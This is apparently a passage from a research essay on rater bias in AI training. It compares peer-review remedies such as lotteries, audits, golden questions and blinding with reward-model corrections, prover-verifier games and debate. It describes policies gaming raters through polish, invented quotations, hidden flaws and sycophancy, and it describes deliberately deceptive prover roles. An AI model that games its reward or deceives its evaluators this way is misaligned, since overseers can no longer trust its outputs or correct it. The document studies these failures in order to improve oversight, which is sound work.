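A different kind of lottery rejects papers before anyone reads them. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, modelled a venue where authors can volunteer for a draw that rejects some of their papers at random. This leaves reviewers more time for the rest. If a share w of all papers reaches review, the random error in review scores is

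σ_eff = σ · w^β

where σ is the error when reviewers read everything, and β sets how strongly error depends on load. The best rule enters only the weaker papers, since they take up reviewers' time but have little chance of acceptance. Authors who care enough about the quality of what they read will enter weak papers voluntarily, though fewer than would be best for everyone.

In the model, doubling the error lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%, and the best lottery more than makes up for that loss. That result depends heavily on the exponent β, which Tang and colleagues set at 8. With that value, removing a tenth of the papers cuts the error by 57% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), which seems far too much. In the two-cue example, the variance of the error is inversely proportional to time, so if reviewers spread the saved hours over the remaining papers, β is only 0.5 and the error falls by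 5%. Reviews might also improve in other ways, for instance if reviewers receive papers closer to their expertise, but such gains seem unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 57%.

Tang and colleagues find some support for the link between load and error in ICLR data, but say that the limited evidence makes the model hard to calibrate. They also cite two experiments at NeurIPS in which separate panels judged the same papers. The panels disagreed on about a quarter of the papers both times, although the later experiment covered five times as many submissions. So error doesn't necessarily rise with submissions, perhaps because the number of reviewers grows too. The model also includes only random error. If all reviewers overrate polish, removing papers at random helps only if reviewers use the time saved to check more.

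### Recording close calls as ties

Randomly discarding comparisons before anyone reads them has the same effect on training as collecting fewer comparisons. The training equivalent of the British Academy's draw is to record close comparisons as ties, so that a slightly more polished response gets no extra reward.

Suppose two answers are equally correct, and raters who have to choose prefer the polished one 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is 0.41. Now suppose raters may declare a tie and do so in 80% of such pairs, while the rest still split 60–40. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for both answers, the polished answer's share falls to 52% and the gap to 0.08. If the developer discards the ties instead, the remaining comparisons still split 60–40 and the gap stays at 0.41, so discarding ties works against the developer by preserving the full reward for polish.

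Even a gap of 0.08 can matter under strong optimisation. With β = 0.1 in the training objective, a policy that initially gives the two kinds of answer equally often would give the polished one 69% of the time at the optimum. With the original gap, it would do so 98% of the time.

Ties could also help with wrong answers if raters declare a tie whenever they haven't found a difference in substance. In the earlier example, quick raters who leaned towards polish chose the correct answer 43% of the time. If those who miss the flaw declare a tie, the correct answer's share rises to 59%, the same as if they had guessed at random. Ties therefore replace the bias towards polish with random error, which more judgements can reduce.

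Letting raters declare a tie works only if they recognise when they haven't found a difference. A rater who believes a fluent argument won't call the comparison close. A tie is also the easiest answer for a rater who wants to finish quickly, so developers would need some other way to tell whether she had compared the responses. The grant lotteries provide no evidence on either problem, because no model learned from their results.

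### Triage and applicants who review each other

Triage saves time by giving each item a quick look and reserving careful review for those that pass. But a hurried first reader may favor proposals that look good over those that are good. If that reader rejects a good but plain proposal, the careful reviewers never see it, so giving them more time doesn't help.

Distributed peer review deals with overload by requiring applicants to review other applications to the same call. Every application brings its own reviewers, so the number of proposals per reviewer needn't rise when applications do. In a trial by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, this made decisions 53–65% faster than usual, according to the UK Metascience Unit. Dementia Researcher reports a similar reduction, from 13–14 weeks with a panel to six weeks. Both figures measure turnaround time,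 so they don't show whether reviewers spent more or less time on each proposal.

UKRI is expanding the method, and RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* lists other funders in the United States and the Netherlands that have tried it. Telescope operators use it too, and UKRI's (2026) guidelines for a call on sustainable AI technologies refer to positive results at the European Southern Observatory.

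The UKRI trial also found that scores became more consistent with more reviewers. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. This is about what averaging would produce if each reviewer made independent errors. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of n scores is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one score. A value of 0.18 for r gives 0.40 for three reviewers and 0.66 for nine. The improvement therefore doesn't suggest that applicants judged unusually well.

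The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had both applicants and a panel judge the same 140 proposals. *Applicants as reviewers*, an evaluation of the trial, reports that the applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel eleven, with only three in common. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 0.8 proposals on average, so the agreement was only slightly better than chance. The foundation's staff had drawn up a shortlist before the panel read anything, so some of the disagreement may come from this triage rather than from the panel.

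The applicants' verdicts were also unstable. Each of the 323 applicants reviewed four or five proposals, and each proposal received about ten reviews. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winners kept their places. Differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores. By the formula above, the average of ten reviews therefore has a reliability of about 0.49. Applicants also compete with the people they review, and the evaluation mentions both the risk of gaming and a perceived lack of expertise.

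Requiring people to review can lower the quality of the reviews. Zhong calls compulsory reviewing by all eligible authors "a slow-acting poison" because people who review only to protect their own papers will do the minimum. He gives no measurements, but his argument points to a limit of the requirement, which keeps the load per reviewer stable but doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time they have.

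Developers can learn only a little from distributed review, because they can already reduce random error by hiring more raters at three minutes each. Triage is more promising, because a developer can send hard comparisons to experts and leave the easy ones to quick raters. If 10% of comparisons get thirty minutes and the rest get three, the average is 5.7 minutes, far less than if every comparison got thirty.

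Hard comparisons are difficult to recognise. Disagreement between quick raters is an obvious signal, but it often misses the errors that matter most here. Suppose that in some pairs, a polished wrong answer fools 80% of quick raters. Three raters will all agree on 52% of those pairs, nearly always in favour of the wrong answer, and the pairs they agree on would never reach an expert.

Developers could instead estimate how long each answer takes to check and send the slow ones to experts. Questions about long documents would then go to experts even when the quick raters are confident. This rule doesn't depend on how convincing an answer looks, but it would miss short answers with hard-to-find errors, so developers should also send experts a random sample of the comparisons that appear easy. None of the funders' trials tested this kind of routing.

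### How often to audit

In a random audit, evaluators check a few items thoroughly and penalize any faults they find. If the penalty is large enough, people have a reason to be careful with every item, since they don't know which ones will be checked.

To see what this requires in training, suppose that a polished wrong answer beats a plain correct one in 70% of quick comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.85. Auditors check a share a of the policy's answers during training. They catch 90% of the wrong answers they check, never reject a correct one, and subtract a penalty P from the reward when they find an error. A polished wrong answer stops paying when

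0.9 · a · P > 0.85

Auditing 10% of answers therefore requires a penalty above 9.4, or eleven times what the wrong answer gains.

Auditing the reward model's training data is usually more practical, because reinforcement learning doesn't then have to wait for human auditors. Suppose that careful raters prefer the polished wrong answer only 10% of the time, and their judgements replace the quick ones in a share a of comparisons. If all labels count equally, the correct answer ranks higher once a exceeds one third. With fewer audits, each careful label needs extra weight, which has to exceed (1 − a) / 2a:

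| Share audited | Minimum penalty on the policy's reward | Minimum weight of a careful label (quick label = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| One third | 2.8 | 1 |

Both columns suggest that rare audits can work if each one counts heavily enough, but large weights and penalties have drawbacks. With a weight of 49.5, one mistaken auditor outweighs 49 quick raters. With a penalty of 94, most wrong answers still earn more than correct ones, while a few lose a very large amount, which makes the reward very noisy. If developers limit penalties to 5 to keep training stable, they have to audit at least 19% of answers.

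Rare audits also affect people's behavior more than a policy's. A scientist who knows the rules may behave well for fear of disgrace, even if she is never audited. A policy learns only from penalties that occur during training. If a kind of error appears in one answer in a thousand, auditing 1% of answers will reach about one such error in every 100,000 answers, which is too few for the policy to learn much. Auditors who know about the error could look for it, but their sample would no longer be random.

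Penalties this large also discourage honest attempts at hard questions. With 10% audits and the minimum penalty, a policy that answers honestly but is right only 60% of the time on some kind of problem would lose an average of 0.34 per answer. If declining to answer avoids the penalty, training may teach the policy to decline. Developers therefore have to decide how much to reward an honest "I don't know".

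The audit threshold of 75% in the author–reviewer game by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) was so high partly because audited authors faced no penalty beyond a lower chance of acceptance. Penalties would lower the threshold, but conferences have had trouble using them. Zhong reports that the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 because their authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers who, for instance, abandoned their reviews. He argues that organisers can use such a harsh penalty only when the evidence is beyond dispute, so they can't use it against the much larger number of shallow reviews. He would prefer a range of smaller penalties.

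The same problem appears in the formula as a low detection rate. If auditors can prove only 10% of wrong answers wrong beyond dispute, and penalise only those, the minimum penalty at a 10% audit rate rises from 9.4 to 85. Developers don't face appeals from the model they are training, so they can penalise on weaker evidence than a conference can.

Two experiments come close to auditing everything. Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, and Liang and colleagues used ratings given after the outcome. Both experiments largely avoided the harm from flawed rewards, but neither shows whether checking 5% or 10% of items would be enough.

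### Golden questions

Developers also need to know whether raters use the time they have. A common method is to mix in "golden questions", comparisons that look like ordinary work but have known answers, and to base part of the raters' pay on how they answer them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed this as a contract between a company and a rater whose effort it can't see. The company uses her answers to estimate how careful she is, and pays her a bonus if the estimate passes a test. Their theory implies that the golden questions should have nearly certain answers and resemble ordinary questions in format. If the answers are uncertain, a careful rater may fail by bad luck, and if the questions look different, a careless one can recognise them and make an effort only on those.

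The researchers selected these golden questions from human preference data with the help of a reward model, and tried them on paid workers on Prolific. The questions revealed how the workers behaved better than the usual survey attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option. This is useful evidence about raters, but not about the behaviour of a model trained on their labels.

A bonus for careful rating has to cover the extra time it takes. Suppose that a batch has 100 comparisons, ten of them golden questions. A hurried rater spends three minutes on each comparison and gets 40% of the golden questions right, while a careful one spends twelve minutes and gets 90% right. If the company pays the bonus for at least eight correct answers, the careful rater earns it 93% of the time and the hurried one about 1% of the time. Care takes fifteen extra hours, worth $225 at $15 an hour,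 so the bonus must be at least $245 to make care worthwhile. At the same rate, the hurried rater's five hours are worth $75. Careful ratings therefore remain expensive even with golden questions, which can't help at all if the software stops the rater after three minutes.

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by much the same team, compares an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. It measures how far the company falls short under each scheme of what it could achieve if it saw the rater's effort directly. With n test items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 items to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the all-or-nothing bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. Steadily rising pay is therefore better when a company can use many test items.

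The same paper proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead of having experts inspect their work. Careful raters can have different tastes, so an expert's disagreement is weak evidence that a rater made no effort. This is a good argument for questions of taste, but the paper's model assumes that careless raters choose at random, which makes them inconsistent. A hurried rater who always picks the more polished answer would be consistent and would pass the check.

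Ordinary golden questions can also fail to catch a rater who judges by appearance. If the correct answer is also the better-looking one, she gets it right without checking anything. Choosing the questions with a reward model may make this more likely, because a reward model that has learned to score polish highly will give its most confident predictions on pairs in which one answer is much more polished. Developers would do better to write some pairs themselves, with a hidden error in the more attractive answer, such as a quotation taken out of context. The attractive answer should be correct in about half of the golden pairs, or raters will learn to pick the plain one.

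The same pairs can test the reward model before training begins. If it usually scores the attractive wrong answers higher, it has already learned the raters' preference for polish, and a bonus for more careful work can improve only the next batch of labels.

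## Hiding or discounting presentation

Careful ratings are expensive. A cheaper approach is to leave rating times as they are and either hide presentation from evaluators or subtract its effect from their scores.

Hiding a useful cue makes individual judgements worse. In the two-cue example, an evaluator with one minute makes an average squared error of 0.60 when she can see the polish. If every answer looked alike, she would have to rely on her check alone, and the error would rise to 0.75. But a policy trained on her scores could no longer raise them by adding polish. Hiding polish is therefore a mistake for ranking existing answers, but may be worthwhile for training a model on the ranking.

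### Hiding who wrote the work

The most studied cue in research on peer review is the author's name. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a web search conference. Each paper went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 raises a 50% chance to 68%.

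Reviewers had bid for the papers they wanted, so those who saw names may have picked authors whose work they already liked. *Pandora's Box* describes a University of Innsbruck experiment that avoided this problem. Some reviewers had not seen an author's name when they agreed to judge an economics paper. They were then randomly given a version that named a Nobel laureate, one that named his little-known former student, or one with no name. The version with the laureate's name got the highest marks.

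Hiding names is harder in grant review because proposals describe the applicant's earlier work. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had staff remove names and institutions from 1,200 real NIH applications. Three reviewers scored each original application, and three others scored the redacted version. Redaction roughly halved the gap between White and Black applicants, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, though the result of the main planned test was not statistically significant. The gap narrowed because White applicants' scores got worse. Those applicants may have lost undeserved credit for reputation, or their proposals may have lost context that they had expected readers to have. Redaction took two to eight hours per application, plus two to four for checking, and reviewers could still name the applicant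 or research group 22% of the time.

The machine learning conference ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) found that the most prestigious authors' scores then fell. Papers rejected under the old system also had more citations than papers rejected under the new one, which suggests that reviewers became better at recognising weak papers. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the conference changed in other ways too. In 2023, ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, tried a compromise by revealing the names after reviewers had submitted their first reviews. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) found that reviewers then changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews.

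Blinding makes reviewing fairer, but it does little about the problem in AI training. An author can't become famous by rewriting a paragraph, so fame is hard to fake, and the cues that are easy to fake stay visible. In the NIH experiment, applications that reviewers rated as better organised and written also got better scores, by about half a point on the nine-point scale for each point of writing. (The same reviewers gave both ratings, so liking the research may have made the prose seem better.)

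### Fixed forms and written criteria

A word limit removes length as a cue. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, a limit of 300 words would have prevented nearly all the padding of reviews. A form with fixed headings removes most differences in layout. Neither standardizes the prose, how confident it sounds or the choice of evidence. NIH applicants already follow a common format and page limits, yet the link between writing and scores was found in their applications.

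Evaluators can also rate specific qualities instead of giving an overall impression. The padding experiment shows that this isn't enough, because padding also raised the ratings for understanding and for support of claims, though it had changed neither. The overall impression should influence evaluators less when they answer a question by looking up a fact, such as "Does this quotation appear in the document?", than when they answer one like "Is the answer well supported?"

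Training rubrics apply the same idea. A rubric removes the reward for a confident tone if no criterion mentions tone, but a longer answer still has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Deducting points for false or irrelevant statements counters this if the judge has time to find them. Qualities the rubric leaves out can also get worse, as the rubric study described earlier suggests.

### Judging a study before its results exist

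Registered reports prevent an exciting result from influencing the decision to publish, which formatting rules can't do. Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the two stages in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Authors first submit the introduction and methods, before they collect or analyse data. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and explained any changes.

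*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but that probably doesn't explain all of it, because researchers are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time.

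Registered reports also seem to be better research. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers, and the registered reports averaged higher on all 19 criteria. The Center promotes the format, however. The studies also weren't randomly assigned to it, so more careful authors may have chosen it.

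Enforcement appears to matter. Pick and colleagues find much clearer evidence for registered reports than for preregistration alone, in which authors publish a plan but no journal reviews it in advance. These plans are often vague, and authors often depart from them without saying so.

In training, the closest equivalent to a registered report is a rubric written before anyone sees the answers, so that an impressive answer can't influence what counts as good. But reviewers of a registered report can still overrate a well-written plan, and a policy can still write a wrong answer that appears to meet every criterion.

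### Subtracting what polish predicts

If evaluators have already seen the polish, developers can try to remove its effect from the scores. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chatbots, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

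P(answer i beats answer j) = σ(r_i − r_j + γ · (style_i − style_j))

Here r is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and γ is the advantage that style appears to give. The ranking uses only r.

The difficulty is that γ may include credit that style doesn't deserve to lose. In the two-cue example, the average one-minute score is 0.4s + 0.2q, where s is polish and q is substance. Raters give 0.4 points for each unit of polish. But an answer with one more unit of polish is also half a unit better on average, which earns it another 0.1. Polish therefore predicts 0.5 points per unit, and subtracting all of that gives

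0.4s + 0.2q − 0.5s = 0.2q − 0.1s

The more polished of two equally good answers now scores lower. An answer that is one unit more polished and 0.4 units better than another also scores 0.02 points lower. The correction counted the real quality of polished answers as part of the raters' bias.

The right correction subtracts only the 0.4s that raters give for polish itself, which leaves 0.2q. To compare the three rewards, suppose that training moves a policy the same distance from its starting model under each (a KL divergence of 0.5), and that enough raters score each answer for their random errors to cancel:

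| Reward | Change in polish | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 0.4s + 0.2q | +0.94 | +0.76 |
| Everything polish predicts removed, 0.2q − 0.1s | 0 | +0.87 |
| Only the credit for polish removed, 0.2q | +0.50 | +1.00 |

In this case, even the excessive correction is better than none. It does more damage if the policy can change an answer's polish without changing its substance, because the correction rewards the policy for making answers less clear.

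If good answers tend to be polished, a fair score should correlate with polish too. In this example, the right correlation is 0.5. Over-correction is easy to miss because a score with no correlation to polish looks neutral.

To discount polish, developers need to know how much credit raters give it when the substance stays the same. They can have raters score plain and polished versions of the same answers, as Feld and colleagues did with economics papers, or they can get gold labels for a sample of answers and estimate the effects of polish and correctness together. If the score changes while the content stays fixed, the presentation may have become either clearer or more manipulative, as Wang and colleagues point out about papers. Developers who want helpful explanations may therefore decide to keep some of the credit for polish.

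The 0.4 also stays useful for longer because it describes how raters judge. The 0.5 depends partly on the old link between polish and substance, which training can break.

If the correction is right, pooling quick judgements works much better, because averaging removes the random errors and no bias towards polish remains. This helps only if one minute of checking reveals something, because no correction can expose a flaw that none of the raters could have found.

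### Rewriting answers before rating

Developers could have an AI model rewrite all answers in one style before raters see them, so that differences in polish affect ratings less. They would then not have to estimate how much credit raters give for polish. For programs, an automatic formatter can standardise the layout without changing what the code does, but it doesn't simplify tangled logic.

In prose, the rewriting model might remove an error or add one. It might also remove contradictions, which helped readers spot wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues. Since training would no longer reward the policy for clear writing, users might need to receive rewritten answers too. None of the work on reward bias discussed here tested this method with human raters.

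### Taking length out of a reward model

Most published corrections act on the reward model. *CoLD* (2025) lists several that correct for length. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word. A "product of experts" trains one component to judge content and another to capture the preference for length. Calibration subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes two more methods, ODIN and Crome. ODIN splits the reward into quality and length parts and discards the length part before training the policy. Crome trains the reward model on altered answers so that it learns to tell real improvements from changes of style.

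Calibration subtracts everything that length predicts, so it carries the risk shown in the two-cue calculation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Across AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after calibration. On mathematics questions, all five favoured longer ones.

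Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead measured the effect of length with correctness held fixed. Their method has four steps:

1. For each question in GSM8K, take a correct answer written by an AI model and have the model make it wordier. The originals averaged 171 words and the wordy versions 477.
2. Feed both versions to the reward model and record its activation h, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score.
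3. Average the activations of the wordy answers, subtract the average for the short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness.
4. When scoring a new answer, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p, and let the last layer compute the score from what remains.

The method needs no retraining, and p shouldn't contain much about correctness because both versions of each answer are correct. An older reward model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Removing p reduced both errors. On a general benchmark, the correlation between the older model's reward and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while its average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

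The correction had a small effect on the accuracy of the answers. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K question, 62.8% of their choices were correct, compared with 62.1% before the correction.

### Biases that survive the correction

The same method worked for hedging. The reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, and removing a hedging direction made the drop smaller in every model.

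Removing a direction failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models agreed with the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction couldn't reduce this without also making the models less willing to agree with users who were right, or causing other damage. Rewards also varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular AI models. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but they show that a model's style is still visible when its name is hidden.

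Correcting a reward model's bias toward one visible feature can leave its biases toward others in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes studies in which reward models still favoured certain formats after a correction for length, and in which lists, markdown and emojis also biased training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets several features at once, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, but researchers still have to identify each one.

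### When the policy finds another cue

The main objection to all these corrections is that training will move on to cues nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small model with a penalty for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
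| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure had moved from length to confidence, which they call bias substitution. Shorter answers also leave less room for doubts and reasoning, so brevity itself may have caused some of the damage. The reward model they used was also one that Fein and colleagues had found to give wordy answers to mathematics questions lower scores. The results may therefore reflect over-correction as much as a shift to new cues.

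A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. The same corrected reward can push different starting models in different directions. To find out what a correction does, developers have to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use it to select answers, then measure correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough of this evidence.

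Defenders of these corrections can reply that each removed cue makes quality harder to fake. Suppose raters give a weight of 0.2 to formatting and 0.2 to apparent evidence, and that evidence takes k times as much effort to fake. Under the other assumptions of the two-cue example, faking gains the policy 0.04 + 0.04/k points. If developers remove formatting and raters' reliance on evidence stays the same, this falls to 0.04/k. But if raters shift the whole 0.4 to evidence, faking gains 0.16/k, which is lower than the original total only if k is greater than 3. If evidence is as easy to fake as formatting, the undeserved credit doubles from 0.08 to 0.16.

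For scientists, k is probably large, because inventing data can end a career. Registered reports are consistent with the reply, since far fewer exciting results appeared after the reward for them was removed, with no sign of lower quality elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note, however, that there is little direct evidence so far of how authors adapt to new controls on AI use. For a language model, inventing a quotation is about as easy as adding a heading. The models that Wen and colleagues studied did it even before training, and no formatting rule prevents it. Invented evidence also harms users more than unnecessary bold text does, so replacing one with the other could leave users worse off even if the policy gets less reward from faking.

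Removing even part of the bias can change which answer wins. In the earlier example of quick ratings, raters found the flaw in a polished wrong answer 20% of the time. Those who found it chose correctly 95% of the time and those who missed it only 30%, so 43% of judgements were right. If standard formatting raised accuracy among those who missed the flaw to 40%, then 51% of judgements would be right and the reward would favour the correct answer. But if the policy then learned to hide its flaws and raters found only 10% of them, the share of right judgements would fall to about 46% and the wrong answer would win again.

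## Making work easier to check and helping the checker

Corrections for polish are fragile when raters miss most flaws. In the example of quick ratings, raters found the flaw in a polished wrong answer only 20% of the time. If they found it 31% of the time, the correct answer would win most comparisons. Raters who found slightly more flaws in the same three minutes could therefore reverse which answer is rewarded. Developers can try to bring this about by training models to write answers that are easier to check, or by helping raters check them.

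### Training a model against a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, worked on legibility, meaning how easily an evaluator can tell whether a solution is correct. They trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's size. Each round of training has four steps:

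1. Collect correct and incorrect solutions, and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher, with a Bradley–Terry loss like the one used for reward models.
2. Tell the prover, at random, to play either a helpful or a deceptive role.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the deceptive role for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
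4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and start again.

The reward that worked best compares a solution's verifier score with the average for the same problem and role. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed in the deceptive role. Any solution that doesn't score above average gets −1, so solutions in the helpful role have to be convincing as well as correct.

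The deceptive role adds convincing wrong solutions to the verifier's training data, so polish is no longer a sign of quality there and the next verifier is less likely to learn to reward it. This works only if the two roles write alike. Under a different reward, they developed styles that a very small classifier could tell apart, and the training went worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier can then learn to recognise the style instead of the errors.

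To test legibility, they gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. Half of the solutions were correct. They left out four people who did no better than chance and analysed 15,983 judgements.

Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to judge. They grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. The contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. With checkability training, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round until the helpful role's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's. The helpful role also solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness (60% against 80%, according to Kim and Lee's 2026 paper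 *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*).

Even a perfectly accurate reward can make work harder to check, because a solution doesn't have to be readable to earn it. It is unclear whether more time would help, since every contractor had the same 45 seconds. Ten minutes would probably be enough to check a solution that was merely long, but might not help with one that made no sense.

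The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution and became less accurate in later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The method also needs problems with known answers, but developers mostly use human ratings where they have no answer key. A verifier trained on hurried ratings instead would learn the raters' mistakes.

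Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining. One model, the solver, learns only to get the answer right. A second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. The translator kept the answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems. The combined system got 56.9% right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model given ordinary prover–verifier training.

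The 22.3% may make the ordinary method look worse than it is, because that model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used no human judges, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. A translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. This matters little in mathematics, where a proof can be checked on its own, but it matters more where an answer depends on judgement.

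### Letting two sides argue

In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Ideally, each side points out errors that the judge has no time to find. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested this with questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Writers who knew the story argued for either the correct answer or a wrong one and chose supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story and the writers' material. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

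In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues also tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, which made almost no difference to accuracy. This is a rare direct test of time per item, but a weak one, because someone reading 250 words a minute could read only a tenth of the story even with the longest limit.

A second experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. The 16 judges could abstain, and under the first pay rule this was worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure. A later rule raised the threshold to 75%:

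| What judges saw | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same, with arguments on both sides | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same, with arguments on both sides | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either pay rule. The pay rule itself had a clearer effect. Judges who read arguments gave about a third fewer wrong answers when the rule gave them a stronger reason to abstain, though they also gave fewer correct ones. This is encouraging for developers who want unsure raters to declare a tie.

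Later experiments were more favourable to debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't see. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without one.

These results conflict less than they seem to. According to Kirchner and colleagues, the arguments in such debates consist mainly of verified quotations. Judges in the 60% group had no quotations, whereas both groups in the five-minute experiment had the quotations and the story. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from showing the judge the relevant evidence.

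However, training both sides to compete does seem to matter. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive. Ordinary RLHF resembles the lone-adviser setup, because the model is rewarded for persuading the rater and nobody argues back. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared one-round debates with pairs of independently trained advisers. The judge saw the same format in both cases but was more accurate when the models had been trained to win debates.

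People who already know the AI's answer are harder to help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. More time for checking can therefore make people surer of a wrong answer, perhaps because they look mainly for evidence that supports it.

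### Critiques and evidence

A single critique may work as well as a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model solve programming and logic problems, then act as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

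In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the critique did not help. The judge also checked the solution much less often when it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a rater who is short of time might well check less often too.

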